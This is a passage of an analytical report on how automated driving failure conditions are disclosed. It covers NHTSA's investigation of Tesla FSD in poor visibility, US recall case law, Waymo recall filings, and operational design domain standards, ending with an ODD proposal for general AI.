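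Tesla posted that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" in reply to a video of a car doing so. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Both statements could be true in the sense that FSD will drive in such conditions and often succeed. But one successful trip is almost no evidence of the failure rate, and a driver who believes either statement has less reason to take over when visibility gets worse.

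Other statements concern driver attention. When asked whether a driver could text while using version 14.2.1, Musk answered "yes", depending on the surrounding traffic. He also shared a video of a driver making and drinking an espresso with FSD engaged. These posts matter to a case about visibility because a late warning is more dangerous to a driver who isn't watching the road. Tesla's website used the phrase "Drives for You", with a footnote in smaller print that the driver must actively supervise the car.

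NHTSA asked Tesla to describe every way it tells people about FSD's limits in poor visibility, before and after purchase and while driving. Because a sentence in a manual doesn't show that owners understood it, the agency separately asked for any research into whether owners' expectations match what the system can do. It also requested data on how quickly drivers react and a list of activities that Tesla considers acceptable while FSD is driving.

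### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla mainly defends using cameras alone on technical grounds. When the company turned off radar in its cars, Musk argued that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal worse, and that humans also drive with their eyes, as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminated the loss of performance in glare. NHTSA noted the method in March 2026 but did not yet know which cars had it, and in July it asked for the tests behind it. The method might well help with glare, but it is less clear whether it helps in thick fog or dust, where the light from an obstacle may never reach the camera.

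Tesla has also claimed that FSD is ten times safer than human drivers, and US senators have asked for proof (Carscoops, *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, 2026). Even if that is right on average, FSD could still perform much worse than average in low sun.

Tesla gave NHTSA an internal paper entitled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of what cameras alone cannot do. In July, NHTSA asked for related emails, meeting notes and test records. The paper's text is not public, and although its title sounds like an admission, engineers may have chosen it for other reasons.

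Tesla had to answer the July letter by August 12, 2026, and could be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for a late or incomplete reply. On August 6, NHTSA extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 requests, including those on the individual crashes, the list of driver alerts and the reduction of false alarms. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that Tesla needed more time to find and compile the material. The answers on which conditions FSD recognises, its detection distances, the quieter alert and the 15 statements were still due in August.

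As of December 5, 2026, no answers from Tesla appeared to be public, and there was no sign of a recall or a closure. Electrek (2026) reported that an engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall. The 12-month target in the old slides would end in March 2027.

The public can read NHTSA's questions about FSD in fog but may never see most of Tesla's answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for the whole of one earlier reply, so NHTSA could not publish any version of it. Tesla later requested confidential treatment of marked information in its submissions on 22 reported incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025) and on 8 incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

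### What nine crashes can show

The nine crashes are good evidence that FSD has failed more than once to detect poor visibility and warn the driver in time. NHTSA selected them because they happened in poor visibility, so they do not show that FSD crashes more often in poor visibility than in other conditions.

To tell whether glare, fog and dust raise the risk of a crash, investigators need to know how many miles people drove with FSD in those conditions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that owners drove 1 billion miles with FSD and had 200 other crashes in good visibility. Investigators still couldn't compare the crash rates without knowing how many of those miles owners drove in poor visibility.

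| Share of FSD miles in poor visibility | Crashes per million miles in poor visibility | Crashes per million miles elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.80 | 0.20 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.9 |

The same nine crashes could mean that poor visibility makes a crash nine times as likely, or slightly less likely. Even if the share were known to be exactly 1%, the ratio would be uncertain because nine is a small number. If crashes occur independently, a count of nine is consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 4 to 17 over the same distance, so the ratio could be as low as 2 or higher than 8. Any crashes that Tesla failed to identify would raise the ratio.

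Dividing the nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles gives one crash for every 356,000 cars, but this figure means little because the July letter counts all cars that have ever had FSD activated, and an owner may have tried it for a month and then stopped paying. NHTSA's public crash data have the same limitation, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. A company whose cars automatically send it data after a crash may also report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call.

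Investigators can't learn from crashes alone how often the warning system works. Suppose drivers using FSD encounter dangerous glare 1,000 times, and the car warns them early enough in 990 cases. If all ten failures end in a crash, investigators who look only at crashes will find that the warning failed every time, although it worked in 99% of encounters. NHTSA would therefore learn more about the alleged defect from the detector's error counts than from another nine crashes.

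In the July letter, NHTSA requested FSD's mileage by month, driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility or software version. Monthly totals can show whether FSD use is growing, but not how much of it happens in fog. A manufacturer that records when, where and in which direction its cars drive could calculate how many miles they drive towards a low sun. It could estimate mileage in fog by matching trips to weather records, or by having people label a random sample of camera images. Comparing FSD with human drivers would require data on human crashes and mileage in the same conditions, since people also crash more in fog.

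NHTSA can seek a recall without a precise crash rate, because the legal test is whether a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. A repeated failure to warn drivers, with a clear technical cause, could meet that test even if nobody ever measures how many miles the vehicles are driven in fog.

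## When does a failure condition require a recall, and what must the notice say?

In the United States, a manufacturer must recall vehicles if they have a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act sets no minimum number of failures or injuries for either the defect or the unreasonable risk. It defines a defect as including "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material", which is nearly circular. Judges worked out most of the details in the 1970s, when General Motors (GM) fought several recalls in court.

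### How many failures make a defect

The first of these cases concerned wheels that broke on GM trucks. GM blamed owners for overloading the trucks. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually called *Wheels*, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a vehicle has a defect if it is subject to a "significant number of failures in normal operation". The number only has to be more than trivial, not a substantial percentage of the total.

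In Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02, NHTSA (2016) explained how it applies these rulings to automated driving. The agency weighs how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, how much the vehicle's safety depends on the part, and how severe the harm is. A car that misjudges the road only in thick fog may fail on a tiny fraction of its trips, but under this test a good record in clear weather would not be enough to rule out a recall.

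Normal operation includes misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. The court wrote that the law also protects an owner who is "lackadaisical" about maintenance. NHTSA says that predictable abuse of automated systems can also make a risk unreasonable. So if a system fails in low sun and its maker could predict that many drivers wouldn't watch the road, the maker can't count on avoiding a recall because the manual told them to.

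Failures that leave no broken part are harder to prove. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered GM's X-Cars, compact cars that the government believed tended to skid because their rear brakes locked. Once the government shows a non-trivial number of failures caused by a defect, the maker has to rebut the case. But cars skid for many reasons, and GM won. On appeal, in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the D.C. Circuit contrasted the government's circumstantial evidence with the broken wheels of the earlier case.

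AI failures look more like the skids. A camera that missed a pedestrian in glare may work properly when an investigator examines it the next day. Investigators then need the car's logs or a comparison with the failure rate of similar vehicles. The court in the X-Car case treated that kind of comparison as relevant.

### When the risk is unreasonable

Past failures can establish a defect, but whether the defect relates to safety depends on the harm it is likely to cause in the future. Makers and regulators estimate this with a risk analysis, a forecast of crashes and injuries. If 500,000 cars will stay on the road for ten more years, and each has a one in a million chance per year of crashing because of the defect, the forecast is five crashes. NHTSA generally looks for a likelihood of a "non-negligible" number of crashes, injuries or deaths, but the rulings give no figure for "non-negligible".

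GM relied on such a forecast in a case about pitman arms, steering parts that could break and leave the driver unable to steer. The trial court sided with GM, but in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), the D.C. Circuit majority held that the government should have won without a trial. Judge Leventhal agreed that the decision for GM should be overturned but wanted a new trial. NHTSA reads the majority's ruling to mean that some defects relate to safety no matter how few injuries they are likely to cause. It lists defects that make a critical component fail, start a fire, cause a loss of control or suddenly move the driver away from the controls.

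The same year, GM argued that a defect in its Rochester Quadrajet carburettor, which could cause engine fires, might not pose an unreasonable risk. The D.C. Circuit applied a "commonsense" approach and rejected the argument, reasoning that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was too many from a part that was clearly dangerous and that GM admitted was defective.

Preventing far more crashes than it causes is a good reason to allow an automated system on the road, but NHTSA's account of the case law contains no rule for subtracting crashes prevented elsewhere when deciding whether to require a recall. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and it has still recalled its whole driverless fleet more than once.

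### Software, and failures that have not happened yet

NHTSA considers software, including later updates, to be "motor vehicle equipment." It said so in response to companies that questioned this during consultation on its 2016 guidance. The guidance sets out the agency's views and is not binding, but the duty to report safety defects comes from the statute and regulations.

NHTSA also holds that a software defect can exist before anything has gone wrong. If engineers know the root cause of a hazard, the agency does not need a record of failures. A developer who finds in simulation that a car ignores a certain kind of barrier, and traces this to a line of code, may therefore have to recall the cars before one hits a barrier on the road, but only if the risk is unreasonable.

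This could discourage a company from investigating causes thoroughly. NHTSA responds that makers have a continuing duty to search for safety problems, and it wants them to contact it promptly about any they find. The rule is also harder to apply to a neural network than to ordinary code, because a network's developers may know exactly when it fails without being able to explain why. The case then depends again on how the system has performed.

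### The five-day report and the owner letter

Under Part 573 of the federal vehicle regulations, a manufacturer must report a defect within five working days of determining that it relates to safety. The report must identify the vehicles, estimate how many have the defect, describe the defect, its risk and the remedy, and set out the events that led to that determination. If some of this information isn't available by then, the manufacturer must send it later.

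The five days start with the maker's decision, not the first crash or complaint. A company that takes two months to decide can still file on time, although NHTSA can investigate whether it should have acted sooner.

Once a defect requires a recall, Part 577 requires the maker to send owners a letter, normally within 60 days of notifying NHTSA. The letter must explain the malfunction, the risk and how to get a free repair. It must also describe any operating conditions that may cause the malfunction, and any precautions owners should take until the repair.

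### Waymo's flooded roads and construction zones

Two Waymo recalls in 2026 show how companies fill in the Part 573 form. The table follows the fields in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers flooded roads, and the July version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers freeway construction zones.

| Field | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
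|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Estimated share with the defect | 100% | 100% |
| Defect | On higher-speed roads, may slow but not stop for a lane that may be too flooded to cross | May enter a construction zone and drive through at speed |
| Safety risk | Loss of control | Greater chance of a collision |
| Cause | Blank | Blank |
| Warning before the failure | Blank | Blank |
| Events described | 1, on April 20 | 6 in Phoenix in April and 7 in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18 |
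| Decision to recall | April 24 | June 8 |
| Interim remedy | Limits on where and when cars drive | Limits on freeway driving |
| Final remedy | In development | Software update, on all driverless vehicles by June 29 |
| Letters to owners | None | None |

Waymo filed both reports on time. NHTSA's reply on flooded roads, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dates Waymo's original report May 1, the fifth working day after its decision. The reply on construction zones, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), dates the original report June 12, the fourth working day after the decision. But Waymo made the construction-zone decision eight weeks after the first event in the chronology.

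The 100% figure means that every car runs the affected software, not that every car will drive into a flood. The field is useful for a bad batch of bolts, where perhaps 3% are weak, but for software shared by a whole fleet it will nearly always be 100%. The form has no field for exposure or the conditional failure rate, so readers can't tell from it how often the cars fail.

In the flood case, Waymo put the most useful technical detail in the chronology. An empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected potentially impassable water and continued at reduced speed. The fault therefore lay in the car's response rather than in detection, and Waymo could have written that in the "cause" field, which it left blank. Waymo also did not give the depth of the water, define a "higher-speed" road or state how often its cars had stopped correctly at flooded lanes.

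The interim remedy reduced the cars' exposure to the failure condition but did not change how often they fail under it. On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads with an elevated risk of flooding. This is sensible when engineers don't yet know how to fix a fault, and a company that controls its whole fleet can do it within hours. But Waymo did not publish which weather or roads it excluded. Transport Topics quoted the company as working on "additional software safeguards". NHTSA told Waymo on May 11 that it had to file an amended report with the final remedy, and no amendment appeared to be public as of December 5, 2026.

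Waymo said its cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and between the cones that marked a closed lane in the Bay Area. It said the system had failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better recognition would not fix a wrong priority. The chronology also refers to "other events" without giving their number.

The first version of Waymo's construction-zone report, which NHTSA received in June, described the remedy only as software improvements and new operating procedures. By July 2 Waymo had added that the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo had also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that entered a zone. Because Waymo had to amend the report, the public got a better description of the fix, but still no test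 results. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep supporting data confidential, as Tesla did with some of its replies about FSD.

Nobody received an owner letter in either case because Waymo owns the cars. That is reasonable under a rule written for car owners, but people at risk, such as passengers and freeway repair crews, would have had to find the recall on NHTSA's website or in the news.

### A completed recall may not have fixed the problem

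In autumn 2026, Waymo's cars again entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo had changed its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The three cars on November 9 entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction, much as the Bay Area cars had in May.

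California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. On November 19 it filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, but it did not yet have a final remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents.

These incidents show that the June update did not eliminate the problem, though the update may have made it rarer. To judge whether it did, an outsider would need to know how many closures Waymo's cars encountered before and after the update, and Waymo does not have to include those numbers in the recall report.

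Waymo's 2025 recall over cars passing stopped school buses raises a similar question. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists 12 traffic citations between September 25 and November 14, 2025, and no collisions. Waymo updated every affected car between November 5 and 17, so that the system would no longer prioritize moving on to avoid holding up other vehicles. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA was examining happened after the company said it had installed the update.

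Follow-up reports might not reveal this sort of problem. NHTSA requires eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, but they mainly track whether vehicles have received the remedy. A software recall can reach 100% completion in two weeks while the cars continue to fail. A much better test would be to count failures after the fix and how often the condition arose.

### A failure condition in one sentence

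Carmakers were issuing notices about failures that occur only under specific conditions well before robotaxis. In 2015 Ford recalled 33,481 F-150 pickup trucks in the US because their adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, could brake unexpectedly. Business Fleet quoted Ford as saying that the radar could misidentify which lane another vehicle was in "when passing a large, highly reflective truck". The F-150 might then brake until it no longer detected the truck in its lane.

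Ford's explanation states the condition, the error and the result. It leaves out how often the error happened, but a driver could act on it by switching off cruise control before overtaking a shiny tanker. Ford had received one report of an accident that might be related and no reports of injuries, according to IndustryWeek's *Ford Recalls F-150 Pickups to Fix Cruise Control Braking* (2015).

NHTSA's *Unexpected Braking using Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) drops the failure condition from its problem description, mentioning only that the truck may falsely detect an obstacle and brake. A driver reading it would not know when to be careful. NHTSA was clearer in Waymo's flood recall, where it changed "slow but not stop" to a warning that a car may "slow and then drive into standing water".

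Dealers had to install Ford's new radar software. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-614* (2016), they had fixed 16,711 trucks in the first reporting period and 25,536, or 76%, by about a year after the recall began. The drivers of the nearly 8,000 unrepaired trucks could still have used a clear description of the failure condition long after the remedy became available.

Nissan also described a failure condition in one sentence, but did not issue a recall. Some 2017 and 2018 Rogue SUVs could brake when nothing was in the way. Nissan attributed this to "unique roadway environments such as certain types of railroad crossings and metal overpasses" and offered free new software for the radar and driver-assistance system. It called the offer a "voluntary service campaign".

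The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned NHTSA in March 2019. According to TribLive, the group said owners had also complained of false braking near traffic lights, bridges and parking structures, and it wanted a recall instead. The words "such as" in Nissan's notice may cover some of these places, but an owner who read it could easily have thought the problem was limited to crossings and overpasses.

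NHTSA opened an investigation that September. NHTSA's *False Automatic Emergency Braking* (2019) records 843 complaints, 14 crashes and 5 injuries among 553,860 vehicles. Nissan said in its defence that it had consulted NHTSA and told customers about the free update. Claims Journal (2019) reported that the agency set out to examine whether those customer-service measures were suitable. The repair was much like Ford's, but recall law does not require a manufacturer running a service campaign to describe the safety risk to owners or report progress to the regulator.

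### Thousands of complaints and no recall

NHTSA's four-year inquiry into unexpected braking by 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars ended without a recall despite far more complaints. In its closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, or one for every 27 of the 695,000 cars, and identified no collisions or injuries.

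Owners typically reported that, at highway speed with nothing ahead in the lane, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many described sunny weather and shadows on the road. Some of Tesla's data matched the timing of its switch to cameras alone. This was a fairly specific possible failure condition, though nobody has published how often the cars braked in shadows compared with other conditions.

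NHTSA gave several reasons for closing the case. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. Following vehicles did not come close enough to cause a collision. Tesla had released software updates in February and March 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

The absence of collisions is the best of these reasons. If the incidents were independent and Tesla or NHTSA would have learned of any collision, zero collisions in 25,900 incidents suggests a true rate below about one in 8,600. The fall in complaints is weaker evidence. NHTSA noted that complaints rose around recalls and news coverage, so they may have fallen partly because publicity faded or because owners stopped reporting a familiar annoyance.

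The severity is also harder to judge than the summary suggests. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is mild braking, at about 1.5 metres per second squared. Losing 20 mph in one second would be about 9 metres per second squared, close to the hardest most cars can brake. The summary does not break down the incidents between these extremes by how hard the cars braked.

By the standard in *Wheels*, 25,900 incidents could well have been enough to establish a defect, but NHTSA considered the safety risk too low for a recall. It added that closing the case did not mean it had found no safety defect, and that it could act again. The Rogue case involved far fewer complaints but 14 crashes. Waymo's single flood incident involved a possible loss of control in a car with no driver to override the system, which helps explain why one event was enough for the company to issue a recall.

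Tesla's "Actually Smart Summon", which moves a parked car to its owner, also stayed below the recall threshold. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reported that all 159 involved minor property damage and that NHTSA considered six software updates an adequate response. The incidents came from "millions of sessions", so in this case the public had some idea of how much the feature was used. If that means at least two million sessions, there was fewer than one reported incident per 12,000.

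When no recall is required, Part 577 does not require a letter to owners. Tesla owners therefore had no right under that rule to be told that sunshine and shadows might set off the brakes, and NHTSA did not summarize the pattern until more than four years after the investigation began. A failure condition can be common, easy to describe and useful to know about without falling under the law's main duty to disclose.

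### Is a software update a "recall"?

Some makers object to the word "recall". When Tesla recalled more than 360,000 cars in 2023 to change FSD, Musk complained that the word was outdated and wrong for an over-the-air update. The owner doesn't have to take the car anywhere, and it may be fixed overnight. Electrek (2026) compared Waymo's flood remedy to a smartphone update, and quoted Waymo's description of the problem as "an area of improvement".

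The complaint has some merit. Waymo's other recall of November 19, 2026 followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. Waymo had finished updating the fleet on November 6, so no cars needed to be returned or repaired by the time it filed the recall. If the public treats every recall as evidence of an unsafe car, a company that reports faults promptly can look worse than one that fixes them quietly.

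The law requires companies to notify people of a safety defect and to remedy it, whether or not either step involves a visit to a dealer. Ford's 2015 remedy was also software. An update by itself leaves no public record of what was wrong, which vehicles were affected or when the company knew. In the Tesla reduced-visibility case, NHTSA had to ask which cars had received the update.

Waymo calls its recalls "voluntary" and "standard steps". They were voluntary in that NHTSA had not ordered them, but a company that has decided its cars have a safety defect must disclose it. A notice headed "safety defect, fixed by software update" would meet most of the makers' objection. It would also tell owners more than the word "recall" does, if the next line named the failure condition.

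## How do operating-envelope documents state where a system should work?

An operating-envelope document lists the conditions in which a system is meant to work, ideally with measurable limits. Makers write it before they put a system on the road, whereas recall notices describe failures that have already happened. In automated driving, the envelope is formally called the operational design domain, or ODD.

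### What goes into an operational design domain

The term comes from SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that also defines the levels of driving automation. The standard defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function. These can include weather, place, time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. A Level 4 system needs no human help inside its ODD. The ODD could be one city street on a sunny day or a whole state in any weather, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *California Prepares Driverless Testing Regulations for the Next Wave of AVs*.

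ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives engineers a structure for writing an ODD, with three main headings:

- Scenery covers the fixed surroundings, such as road types, junctions, tunnels and roadworks.
- Environmental conditions include weather, light, dust and smoke.
- Dynamic elements are the things that move, including other road users and the vehicle itself.

An entry for rain and visibility on a motorway might look like this, with invented limits:

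| Attribute | Inside the envelope | How the car measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | Up to 8 mm per hour, averaged over 5 minutes | Windscreen rain sensor |
| Visibility | At least 150 metres | Greatest distance at which the sensors detect roadside posts |
| Standing water | No deeper than 2 cm in the lane | Cameras and wheel slip |
| Speed | Up to 100 km/h | Wheel sensors |

"Moderate rain" would be much less useful, because an engineer and a driver could disagree about whether it was falling.

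The limits also depend on one another. At 100 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road needs about 110 metres to stop, so 150 metres of visibility leaves a margin. At 130 km/h it needs about 181 metres, so the same visibility limit would be unsafe. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call the list of parameters and their ranges the taxonomy, and the relations between parameters the ontology. They consider the ontology much harder to write in advance, especially where it depends on something as complex as weather.

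### Unsafe behaviour with nothing broken

ISO 26262, the older standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, covers malfunctioning parts and software. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers what engineers call "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when everything works as built but the design isn't good enough for the situation. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver looking at a phone.

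In this standard, a triggering condition is a feature of a situation that sets off the unsafe behaviour. For example, low sun is a triggering condition if it makes a working camera miss a stopped lorry. The term is slightly broader than "failure condition", because a triggering condition need not make failure much more frequent than it is elsewhere.

The standard divides scenarios in two ways, by whether the developer knows about them and by whether the system behaves safely in them.

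| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A dry road in daylight, which the team has tested | Low sun, in which the team has seen the camera miss vehicles |
| Unknown | A carnival float that nobody thought of but the car would handle | A pedestrian in reflective strips, before anyone has tested one |

The aim is to shrink both unsafe boxes until the remaining risk is acceptable. A team can reduce the known unsafe scenarios by improving the system or by removing the triggering condition from the ODD. It has to search for the unknown ones, using the methods described earlier, and each one it finds moves into the known row.

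A team can estimate how quickly it would run into new scenarios, even though it can't count the ones nobody has found. Suppose the team drives for 10,000 hours and encounters 40 triggering conditions, 12 of them only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule, uses the number seen only once to predict new discoveries. Here it predicts about 12 new conditions in the next 10,000 hours, or about one every 830 hours. This works only if future driving resembles past driving, so the estimate is of little use for a move to a snowier city.

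### An envelope does not list the failures inside it

An ODD lists the conditions a maker has designed a car for, but the car can still fail often in some of them. Under the sample entry above, a car might miss one cyclist in 50 at dusk in rain of 6 mm per hour. The entry would still be accurate because that rain is within the limit, but readers wouldn't learn about the missed cyclists from it. To warn them, the maker would need a separate list of failure conditions inside the envelope and the failure rate under each.

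A maker that finds a condition in which its system fails can fix the failure, exclude the condition from the envelope, or leave it inside and disclose it. Waymo excluded such a condition when it kept its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. But a system can avoid a condition only if it can detect it. The Mazda in Kidd and Spivey's tests could not exclude pedestrians wearing reflective strips, because it would have to detect the pedestrians first. It could exclude all unlit roads at night, but then the brake would not operate in many cases where it would have helped.

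### California's disclosure rule

California already requires companies to disclose some failure conditions. Under the Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, an applicant for a driverless testing permit must give the department its intended operational design domain (ODD). The applicant must also identify all "commonly-occurring or restricted conditions", such as weather, traffic and road features, in which the vehicle is "unable to operate reliably" by itself. It must explain how the system recognises weather bad enough to require a stop, and how it safely ends automated driving outside the ODD.

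The state approved the current text on April 28, 2026, after public comment periods in April 2025, December 2025 and January 2026, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*. In its reasons for the revision, the DMV describes its changes to the paragraph on unreliable conditions as non-substantive.

The rule does not define "reliably" or require a failure rate, so one company might report a condition that another leaves out. The phrase "commonly-occurring" could exempt a rare condition in which the car nearly always fails. Companies must publish a plan for police and firefighters that describes the ODD, including its area, road types, speeds, weather and hours. They must also send the DMV the list of conditions in which the car is unreliable, but the paragraph that requires this list does not require anyone to publish it.

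Companies that want to move beyond testing apply under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. A testing applicant must name the conditions in which its car is unreliable and state how the car disengages. Article 3.8 has a similar paragraph but joins the two duties with "or", so on a literal reading a company could describe the mechanism and skip the list. The DMV probably did not intend this, because a later paragraph requires the company to explain how its car reacts to the conditions it has disclosed.

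The California DMV can suspend a driverless testing permit if cars operate outside the ODD in the application. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also describes powers to limit where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars drive. The DMV's ban on Waymo's driverless freeway service in November effectively reduced the company's ODD. A company has to apply for a modified permit to expand a testing ODD to new areas, road types or hours, or to remove a restricted condition.

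The revision also changed the evidence the DMV receives. Companies used to report every "disengagement", or every time automated driving ended, but drivers often take over for routine reasons. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the agency no longer considers this the most meaningful measure of safety. Companies testing with a driver must instead report takeovers caused by system failures, with the time, the location and a cause from a list that includes weather, road surface and construction. They report each vehicle's monthly mileage only as a total, so the DMV can count failures in rain but can't calculate the failure rate in rain. NHTSA has the same problem with Tesla's crashes in fog.

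### The UN regulation

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires these systems to drive at least as well as a competent human. UN News (2026) expected it to enter into force in about a month, but countries in the underlying treaty have six months to object, starting from a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on July 30. The regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. It was therefore not in force as of December 5, 2026, and will enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

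The forum adopted a companion global technical regulation at the same time. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, reports that makers must describe the ODD's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users. But the UN working group listed a taxonomy for describing ODDs among the subjects that the first versions do not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes the group's papers. Two makers could therefore describe the same fog in different terms, and a regulator would struggle to compare their limits.

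The group's draft guidance also suggests that a company expanding to a new city might not need to change its ODD if the city falls within the existing limits, but that different traffic laws or driving habits would require an amended safety case (proposal on GlobalAutoRegs). A safety case is the maker's structured argument that the system is safe. Keeping the same ODD is sensible for weather and road types, which a maker can measure. It is riskier for conditions that nobody listed, because those are the most likely to differ between cities without anyone noticing.

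### Noticing the edge of the envelope

Written limits protect people only if the system, or someone watching it, notices when conditions cross them. California's deployment rule requires makers to certify that their vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside their operational design domain, and to explain what a vehicle does if it ends up outside anyway. Usually the vehicle asks a driver to take over or comes to a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition".

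Measuring a condition takes time. Under the sample entry above, if rain of 60 mm per hour began after dry weather, the five-minute average would take 40 seconds to exceed 8 mm per hour. A car at 100 km/h would travel 1.1 kilometres in that time. Averaging over a shorter period would reduce the delay, but spray from a lorry might then stop the car unnecessarily. The maker could also set the limit well below the point where failures start, so that the system still works during the delay.

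Some limits are hard to measure, such as the point at which visibility becomes too poor for a Tesla's cameras. Stopping can also be dangerous. California requires companies testing driverless cars to report each month on vehicles that became stuck, including whether any were on railway tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle.

### Can makers use envelopes to shift blame?

A maker can exclude any conditions its system handles badly. If the manual rules out low sun, the maker can tell a driver who crashes in low sun that the system was never meant to work there, even though the driver had no good way of judging how low was too low. One part of California's deployment rule could support that argument. Before first use, buyers must accept an agreement certifying that they are fully aware of and understand "any and all capabilities and restrictions" of the system, though few could honestly certify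 that. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes a similar tactic in AI more generally, in which developers shift accountability to a person by adding them as a "human in the loop".

Defenders of envelopes can reply that every machine has limits, and that people are safer if the maker writes them down. The California rule makes the excuse harder to use. If a maker has certified that its car cannot drive itself in thick fog, and the car crashes while doing so, the crash is evidence against the maker. A robotaxi has no driver to blame, and its operator loses fares if the envelope excludes a common kind of weather. US defect law, as described earlier, also counts foreseeable misuse.

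The reply is convincing for systems that enforce their own limits. It is much weaker for driver assistance such as FSD, because California's permit rules cover only Levels 3 to 5 and FSD is Level 2. With driver assistance, the driver has to enforce the envelope, so a written exclusion seems fair only if an ordinary driver could notice the limit in time. Drivers can follow "do not use after dark" because they can see that it is dark, but they can't follow "do not use when visibility is below 150 metres" unless the dashboard displays the visibility.

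### An operational design domain for general AI

General-purpose language models have nothing comparable. In March 2023, Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, proposed extending the ODD to all kinds of AI systems. The paper appeared in a research archive in June 2026. Khlaaf argues that a general model has too many possible uses for auditors to assess its risk without a defined envelope. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design under particular requirements, and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. By this reasoning, a developer should assess a model separately for each intended use.

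The proposed ODD has five categories:

- the application, with 17 examples such as law, human health and finance
- the people involved, from end users to those whose data the model learned from
- the "vector", meaning the parts and interfaces through which harm could arise, such as sensors, training data or an API
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and language
- the assets at stake, such as data, money and computing equipment

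An assessor goes through the categories to identify hazards, then rates each hazard by severity and probability. Khlaaf leaves the method for estimating probability to others.

These categories are useful for deciding what a system is for and who it could harm, but less useful for identifying when it fails. ChatGPT Health gave poor advice on worsening asthma and good advice on textbook strokes, yet both cases fall under "human health". None of the five categories sets a limit on conversation length or covers a frightened patient's tone, although a developer could add these conditions, and Khlaaf encourages additions.

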